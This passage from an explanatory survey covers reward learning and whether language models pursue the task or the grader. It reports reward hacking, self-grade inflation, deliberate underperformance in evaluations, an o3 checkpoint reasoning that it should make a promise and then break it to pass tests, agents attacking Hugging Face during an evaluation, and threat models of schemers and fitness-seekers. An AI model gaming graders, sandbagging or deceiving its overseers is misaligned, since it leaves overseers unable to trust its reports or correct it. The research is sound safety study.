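The robots trained on the learned reward were good at maximising it. On the feeding task, one such robot scored 277 by the learned reward, while a robot trained on the true reward scored 124. By the true reward, they scored −27 and 129 respectively.

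In nearly all the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned that a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth is better, when it should have learned that a smaller distance is better. If 5 centimetres in front of the mouth counts as +5, then 5 centimetres behind it counts as −5, which is better than reaching the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

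This reward model had learned neither the target nor the labeller's opinion of it. The simulated labeller would have given the spoon behind the head a low rating, but such attempts were too rare in the data for the network to learn this, so it did worse than a human simulator would have.

Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching robot, which had learned to spin because joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant input. Mistakes in the preferences made the robots much worse, even though the reward model's test accuracy stayed high. One group of reward models was 99.5% accurate on held-out comparisons but produced worse robots than models that had learned from less data and were 98.5% accurate.

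Hiding a relevant fact from the reward model did even more damage. When the model couldn't observe whether the food stayed on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot with the same limited view still succeeded 99.0% of the time if it trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising robots for straying from the situations in the training data, but the robots exploited the penalty too and did worse.

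Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the results don't show how common it is. The reward models were small networks that started with no knowledge of spoons or mouths, and a program generated the preferences. A later paper, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls the failure *reward confusion* and mentions a related one in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right, and some agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that in such cases the agent can go wrong even though the training reward is correct.

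### Weak teachers and strong students

A large language model learns a great deal before anyone gives it labels, so the labels may only have to indicate which of its existing concepts people want. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the fallible human. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Another copy of the large model trained on correct answers to show what it could do at best. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

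(student − weak teacher) / (best case − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the best case 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the best case. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst on the task closest to value learning, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. On that task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

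The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. A student that got everything right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. The actual students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, which is possible only if they shared some of the mistakes. In the ChatGPT task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. It seems to have learned the intended concept early and the teacher's errors later. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the true answers.

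Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues strengthened this tendency by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the term raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student then matched the truth more closely than it matched the labels it had trained on. The term didn't help everywhere, and when the gap between teacher and student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

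### Errors that a student can predict

A student's accuracy can depend on the kind of errors its teacher makes. Suppose a teacher answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If its mistakes are random, the correct answer is the more probable label for every question, so a student that always picks the more probable label can reach 100%. If the teacher instead gets exactly the longest 20% of questions wrong, the wrong answer is the more probable label for those questions, so a student that predicts the labels perfectly will score 80%.

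Burns and colleagues found this pattern in a small experiment on science questions. The student and teacher were both simple classifiers that took the internal activity of the same language model as input, but the teacher could use only some of the student's features. The student could therefore reproduce the teacher's errors, and it was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. In another test, they gave full language models wrong labels for the longest questions, and the models learned these errors much faster than those of a real weak model.

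Human errors are probably the predictable kind. Language models learn from human writing and become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, but they get no comparable practice in predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency* and warn that it may make their results look better than they would be with human teachers.

They also worried that GPT-4 had already been trained on text containing many of the tasks. To check, they used an older image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for networks that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The larger student scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so it still recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's score and its own score with correct labels.

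One of their probe experiments separates what a network contains from what it uses. A probe fitted with true answers scored 72% on average on the large model before any further training, and training the whole model on true answers gave 82%. After the model was trained on the weak labels instead, a new probe fitted with true answers scored 78%, clearly better than the model's own answers after the same training. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the truth easier to extract, even though the model's output didn't make full use of it. Because this probe needed true answers, it shows that the model contained the information, but not that anyone could have found it without those answers.

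### What later work makes of the gain

Later research has mostly tried to explain why students outperform their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.08 and ε 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.13. The student improves on its teacher by disagreeing with it, as long as ε is small. But a student that can reproduce every one of the teacher's errors has a misfit of about zero, and then the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. The paper also objects that analyses of this kind often assume the truth is among the functions the student can learn, and don't explain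 why the student usually has to be larger.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes another theory from 2024, which applies when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. Other explanations rely on stronger *regularisation*, which discourages complicated solutions, or on stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) starts from a simple mathematical setting with none of these advantages and looks at how many examples the weak model labels.

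None of these explanations requires the student to distinguish what the teacher says from what is true. A student may avoid its teacher's errors only because they are hard to learn, and it would lose that protection once it could predict them well. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that work in this field generally assumes clean data, whereas real teachers and data often have systematic biases.

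*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a model without a teacher, using labels that the model generates itself. The method chooses labels that, according to the model, all seem to reflect a single concept. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way, with no human labels, had an average score comparable to that of a version trained on production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

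This goes well beyond the toy settings of earlier unsupervised work, and it suggests that we can elicit much of what a model has learned without human-supplied labels. It doesn't show whether the labels reflect the truth or what a well-informed person would say. The latter is also a single concept, and a model that has read a great deal of human writing probably has it. The two concepts would give different answers only where well-informed people are wrong.

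### A model that is wrong when Bob asks

If a network that gives wrong answers still represents the right ones, a probe might find them without being trained on the right answers to the hard questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when "Bob" appears. On addition problems, for instance, Bob's rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Training each of 8 base models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 models.

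A probe's score is how often it rates a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted with the correct answers on Bob's prompts did almost as well as one fitted on Alice's, so the models still represented the correct answer when they gave a wrong one.

The test for separate representations was to train a probe only on Alice's prompts and then apply it to Bob's. Alice's prompts are ambiguous because a probe that predicts her answers might be tracking the correct answer or whatever the model is about to say. On Bob's prompts, the best kind of probe mostly tracked the correct answer and recovered 89% of the gap between the two contexts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 0.79, which is about 75% of the way from the 0.53 of a probe that followed Bob's errors to the 0.87 of one that had the true answers.

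These figures come from the middle of the network. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, so picking the wrong layer could have produced Bob's opinion. Methods that need no labels rarely made this mistake, but they were less accurate. They also did worse with all the data than with only the easy questions from Alice.

The models therefore represented the truth separately from Bob's answers, but on Bob's prompts their output followed his errors. A probe can also read a signal that the network doesn't rely on. When Mallen and colleagues altered the internal activity along the directions their probes had found, a direction computed simply as the difference between the average activity for true and for false statements affected the output far more than the directions from two other kinds of probe.

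The design may also have made separation easier. Each model was trained to answer as both Alice and Bob, so it still had to work out the truth to answer as Alice. A model trained only on mistaken labels would not have to do this. Bob's errors also followed simple rules and were marked by an obvious cue, his name, whereas a real labeller's mistakes are not marked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a similar contrast by training a model with several stated levels of oversight quality, in the hope that it will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

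### When all the sensors agree

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, set a harder test, in which the network learns only to predict measurements and never has to state the truth where it differs from them. In one of their four datasets, each example is a short computer program about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector act on the vault, and then three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed list of them includes a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code has rigged the other two measurements, so all three indicate a diamond that isn't there.

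The other datasets contain stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors, texts that go through a series of edits, and computer functions that may pass their tests and still be wrong. Each has a *trusted* part without tampering, where the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part with some fakes that the learner can't identify. The task is to score real successes higher than fakes.

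In the stories, a probe fitted with the true answers did this almost perfectly, so the network contained the relevant information. But probes fitted on the trusted part, which is essentially the method that worked for Alice and Bob, scored well below 0.5, meaning they preferred the fakes. Perhaps the method failed here because training had not made the network keep "the AI made the money" separate from "the auditors will find the money".

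The method that did best on the stories learns from failed attempts at tampering. If a thief leaves a hard rock that doesn't shine, the measurements disagree. Roger and colleagues fitted a probe to recognise what such cases have in common inside the network, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agree. When three labellers fall for the same plastic strawberry, their labels show no sign of the error, but here the failed attempts elsewhere in the data give the learner some evidence of what tampering looks like.

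Even so, this probe was far from perfect on the stories. On the edited texts it beat the simplest methods but fell short of a probe with the true answers, and on the computer functions no technique beat the simplest methods. Failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the edited texts or the functions. On the diamonds, four techniques clearly beat the simple ones, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the probe with the true answers. They are well short of it in the results section but close to it in the summary.

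Roger and colleagues produced all the fakes themselves, using hand-written rules or GPT-4, and no AI was trying to get past the detectors. Their tests therefore leave out the hardest part of the diamond problem, in which the system searches through many plans for one that looks good. If the detector's output helped determine which plans looked good, the search would favour any form of tampering that the detector missed.

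## Do current language models pursue the task or the grader?

A network that represents the target separately from the label may act on either one. A student can know exactly how an exam differs from the skill it measures and still study only for the exam. To find out which one a language model pursues, researchers need situations in which doing the task and scoring well require different actions.

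A model asked to repair a program may instead write code that works only for the cases the tests check. It may do this because it values a high score, because such code often passed in training and it now writes it out of habit without considering the score, or because it misread the task and assumed the user only wanted the tests to pass. The code looks the same in all three cases, but a clearer request would correct only the misreading. Different training might break the habit, but a model that values the score would look for another way to raise it.

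### What training selects for

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris described how training selects among motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A later elaboration, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, draws the possible consequences of a model's actions during training as a causal graph. For a coding task, a simplified version runs:

task done → tests pass → high score → training strengthens whatever chose the action → the same pattern guides the model in deployment → long-term power

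*Deployment* is the use of a model after training. The graph has a separate arrow from shortcuts to "tests pass" because a shortcut can make the tests pass without the task being done. Models with different motives aim at different parts of the graph. The table lists Mallen and Shlegeris's categories, which are the kludge, the fitness-seeker and the schemer, and adds the two cases in which a model is trying to do the task.

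| Motive | What it aims at | If the model learns that the grader now rewards something else |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | "Task done" | It keeps doing the task |
| Doing a misread task | A mistaken version of "task done" | It carries on, unless the news changes its view of what the user wants |
| *Kludge*, a bundle of habits | Things that tended to lead to a high score, such as passing tests or flattering the user | It keeps its habits until further training changes them |
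| *Fitness-seeker* | The high score, or selection for deployment | It does whatever now scores well |
| *Schemer* | Long-term power, which it can pursue only if it reaches deployment | It does whatever now scores well, as long as that helps it reach deployment |

Suppose the grader rewards the intended behaviour on 95 of every 100 tasks and a shortcut on the other five. A model that always does the task as intended scores 95. A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge with the right five exceptions can all score 100. Training therefore favours these three over the model that does the task as intended, though inoculation prompting may reduce that model's disadvantage. The scores don't favour any of the three over the others.

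According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the outcome then depends on which patterns are easiest for training to produce. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a habit that suits one kind of task, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also has to reason that scoring well serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, the reasoning might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This argument is about what is likely, and it omits the effect of a model reflecting on its own motives, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges might be the dominant cause.

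The last column of the table suggests an experiment that involves changing what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same, then seeing whether its behaviour changes to match the new belief. Most of the evidence on language models comes from weaker tests.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control of their reward in one of three conditions. The models did single-digit arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, and summarised news stories in one sentence. An external measure scored each answer. In the *control* condition, that score was the reward. In the *honest* condition, the models also graded their own answers, but the grades didn't affect the reward. In the *selfgrade* condition, the models' own grades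 were the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

Africa and Ting prove that an ideal reward maximiser would inflate its grades here, much as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent would use its delusion box.

The experiment showed the same pattern. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, and its accuracy was about 0.05, against about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where they gained nothing by it, so control of the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

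The models got the same self-grading prompt in both conditions, so a misreading can't explain that difference. A habit can explain it, because a high grade earned reward after any answer, and training therefore strengthened the tendency to give one. The training algorithm also adjusted the answer and the grade together, so it reinforced a bad summary whenever a perfect grade followed it. This could all happen without the model valuing reward. To test whether the trained models do value it, someone could convince them that low grades now earn the reward and see whether their grades fall. Gaming also didn't always replace the task, since Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

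### Models that reason about graders

Larger models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about how they will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced such reasoning through part of the training of o3, one of its older reasoning models. *Metagaming* means reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task doesn't mention. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

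Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers containing a remark that this was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That remark never appeared on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased there too. The trend also appeared in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

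One comparison suggests that this reasoning depends on incentives. In one version of a question-answering test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In another, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. A verbal habit triggered by any mention of a test would not easily explain this difference. But more reasoning about oversight didn't always lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, the rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end of training as at the start.

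Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether o3 had started behaving well for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In the question-answering test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

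Newer models show similar signs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises several from system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. Early in training, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit it. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recorded a higher rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

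The trend isn't uniform, though. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. (A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training.)

A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, it found that internal signals differed between tasks that were easier to game and tasks that were harder to game, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so it does use its information about graders.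 But this doesn't show that it pursues a high score, because a model with separate habits for different kinds of grader would use that information too.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer. METR has since asked companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

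### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment that the causal graph suggests. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised this as a test. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

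They therefore taught the beliefs through further training on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The documents described what a grader rewards but never how AI models behave, because a model could simply copy any behaviour they described. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had similarly used the technique to give a model beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly.

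Changing one belief at a time produced confusing results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with European law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that aims to please the user might follow the grader's preference because it treats that preference as evidence of what the user wants.

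To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f and the user prefers the alternative. The other learned the reverse. If R is how often each copy uses f, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants f, user doesn't) − logit R(user wants f, grader doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a model that follows a fixed habit has a gap of zero. The features were mostly matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The logit keeps the measure sensitive when a model already uses a feature nearly always or hardly ever.

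Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model had already leaned towards the grader.

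They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

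In another test, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| What the model has learned | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

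In the units of the formula, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the bottom row, and one acting only from habit would have broken it equally often in both rows. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it was given any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This would be expected if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished work. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower both figures.

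The method also found a difference between ordinary models and models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. A model that had learned only those cheats should not change how it builds lists when the grader's preference changes, so a collection of narrow habits explains this result poorly.

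Rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in other situations too, as MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. They write that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself, a possibility that Denison and colleagues had investigated in language models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). But a model can reason a great deal about graders without this wider misbehaviour. OpenAI ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations on o3 during its capabilities training and found no misbehaviour, and o3 had rarely succeeded in gaming its training tasks.

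The documents are still an imperfect way to change beliefs. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but didn't mention that the leadership preferred double ones. A model that recalls only one of these preferences may believe it is doing what everyone wants. The evidence for the rise during training also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks.

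### Knowing what people want and doing something else

In another transcript, the late checkpoint did recall that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail if it admitted defeat, so it should make the promise and break it. This transcript shows that a model can represent the difference between what its developers want and what scores well, and still pursue the score. Højmark and colleagues picked it as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way. The defender's argument in Grace's comment thread needed the AI to care about the target as well as distinguish it from the label, and o3's training never rewarded it for caring where the grader could not detect the difference.

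*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests whether a model follows the task or the grader when choosing a number. The prompt gives the model an instruction but also hints that the grader will reward an odd number instead. Late o3 checkpoints followed the hint more often than early checkpoints or the finished o3 did. They did so under different names for the reward, and even when the hint took great effort to decode.

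The late checkpoint sometimes used the hint even after the experimenters told it, more and more emphatically, that they did not want it to and that doing so would be misaligned. If it had simply misread the task, this explanation should have stopped it. Warnings that people would review its reasoning didn't stop it completely either, and it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. The boundary between misreading and score-seeking is unclear here because the model had the right information about what people wanted but argued at length against believing it, and its arguments tended to favour the answer with the higher reward.

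Habits can also lead a model to act against what it knows. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward-pursuit*. Claude Opus, for example, sometimes presents unfinished work as finished. A user can get it to agree that this is unwelcome but can hardly get it to stop. If the model were trying to please the user, or even to seem pleasing, knowing this should change its behaviour. The paper therefore interprets the behaviour as an overpowering urge left over from training, which fits Turner's view that reward strengthens habits without becoming the goal.

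The same author accepts that models also adapt to what they think a grader wants, citing results from Højmark and colleagues. The two patterns may occur in different situations. One of the metagaming researchers replied that users often see models game their tasks in everyday coding, so the problem isn't confined to tests. Another commenter suggested that which pattern appears depends on how easily a model can guess the scoring rule. When the grader is complicated and the request is realistic, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeker would then be useful and look well-behaved until it found a grader it could predict. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

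### What the score is for

A model whose behaviour follows the grader may want the score for its own sake (a fitness-seeker) or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals (a schemer). Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two, because both would adapt to the grader. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks reinforcement learning most likely produces models that want reward only within the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Anders considers it moderately likely that training instead produces models that look further ahead and protect their goals by scoring well.

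Even "the score" can mean several things. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted by a factor γ at each step:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 now gives a higher return than a reward of 1.5 one step later, which counts for only 0.75. A model that wants the highest total reward for the episode would wait for the 1.5, while one that wants the highest return on its present action would take the 1. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, and in that case the two motives lead to the same behaviour. Redwood Research thinks the model that cares only about its present action may be safer, because a single action is rarely enough to seize power. It worries more about *influence-seekers*, which are harder to notice because they would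 give up reward to stay in use.

Redwood Research proposes *honest tests* to help find models that want reward now. Developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. A schemer should refuse, because accepting would expose it. One commenter on the toy environment argued that o3 had in effect already taken such a test. The commenter thought o3 was probably close to wanting reward on the current episode, because a schemer would hardly have used the hint so openly. The experimenter disagreed, because the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training and so had little reason to think that chasing reward openly would have any downside, whatever its longer-term goals.

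The experimenter also doubts that an honest test would work on this checkpoint, because the checkpoint responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think. Redwood Research warns that if developers train a model until it passes the test, the model may learn only to disbelieve the offer.

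## Can training be changed so that models separate target from label?

The late o3 checkpoint could recall what OpenAI's leadership wanted and still act to satisfy the grader, because training had rewarded it only for what the grader could detect. Researchers have tried several ways to change this. They can design a learner to treat its reward function as evidence of what the designers want, or set up training so that an agent's action can't affect how that action is rated. They can also train a reward model to ignore features that merely accompany quality, or explain in the training prompt why a bad answer is earning a good label.

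### A reward function as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants it to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but doesn't consider other terrain. After deployment the robot reaches lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and drives in.

Alice's reward function is the label here, and what she really wants is the target. *Inverse reward design* has the robot treat the function she wrote, the *proxy*, as an observation about her wishes that makes sense only in the setting where she wrote it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what they truly want:

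P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training by following the proxy).

The number β measures Alice's skill. If it is 0, her choice says nothing about what she wants, and if it is large, she almost always picks one of the best proxies available. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true reward has weights w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

φ counts the events in training when the robot follows the proxy, such as steps on grass and targets reached. w·φ is the reward those events would earn under the weights w, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written.

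No route in training crosses lava, so the lava count is 0 whichever proxy the designer chooses. Her choice therefore fits a true reward of −10 for lava exactly as well as one of 0 or +10. The robot keeps its prior beliefs about lava, even though the function she wrote implies a definite weight for it.

This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A shortcut over one square of lava takes 4 steps, and a detour takes 8. If the lava's weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the shortcut's total reward is −4, 6 or 16, which averages 6, while the detour's is 2. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, because averaging over the possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst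 case, much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. It then takes the detour, because the shortcut could yield −4.

In another test, the robot has two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. After training, one sensor classifies lava as a target and the other classifies it as grass. A proxy based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't tell which one Alice meant. It heads for terrain that both sensors classify as a target, so its choice doesn't depend on which one she meant.

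These tests gave the robot a ready-made indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it saw each square only as 50 numbers, whose typical values depended on the terrain. Lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The robot still avoided lava that Alice had forgotten to penalise, and did so more reliably when her reward function used the 50 numbers directly. When she had first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

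Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, and that their model of Alice's errors leaves out systematic biases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, spells out that the robot has to know in advance the proxy, the options Alice chose from, and how it would have behaved under each option.

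Alice also finishes writing before the robot does anything, so the robot cannot influence her. If she kept revising the reward function while the robot worked, the formula would treat each revision as her free choice, even if the robot had caused it. Everitt and Hutter designed their consistency constraint for an agent in that position.

### Rating an action that the agent didn't take

Most feedback arrives while the learner is acting. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

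In their method, a supervisor rates actions by *approval*, taking their later consequences into account. The agent can therefore be myopic and choose whatever earns the most approval now. But in ordinary training, the supervisor rates an action after the agent has taken it. If that action tampered with the rating, the agent never receives an honest rating of the tampering.

*Decoupled approval* draws two actions independently from the agent's current *policy*, its probabilities of choosing each action. The agent carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. Training then uses the rating only to adjust the probability of k. If δ(k) is the honest approval of k and c is the distortion caused by a, the agent sees the rating δ(k) + c. Write g(k) for the change in the network that makes k more likely. The average update is then

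E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on a, which is drawn independently of k. The average of g(k) is zero because the agent's probabilities always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The last term is therefore zero, and on average the agent learns as if nobody had distorted the ratings.

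For example, suppose working has an honest approval of 1 and pressing a button has an honest approval of 0, but a press adds 10 to the next rating. Let p be the probability that the agent presses the button.

| How the supervisor's question is chosen | Average rating of working | Average rating of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| It is always about the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| It is drawn separately | 1 + 10p | 10p |
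| It is drawn separately, but a press raises only the ratings of pressing | 1 | 10p |

With separate draws, working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent presses. This relies on the distortion being the same for every question. In the last row it isn't, and training favours pressing once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. Another example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is helpful. They think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if the agent rarely tries self-aggrandizing actions. In this example, p would have to start below 0.1.

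Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering. REALab stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent should gather the small apples first, then stand on a sensor to open the door. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

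They used two standard learning algorithms: a policy gradient method, as in the formula above, and *Q-learning*, which estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
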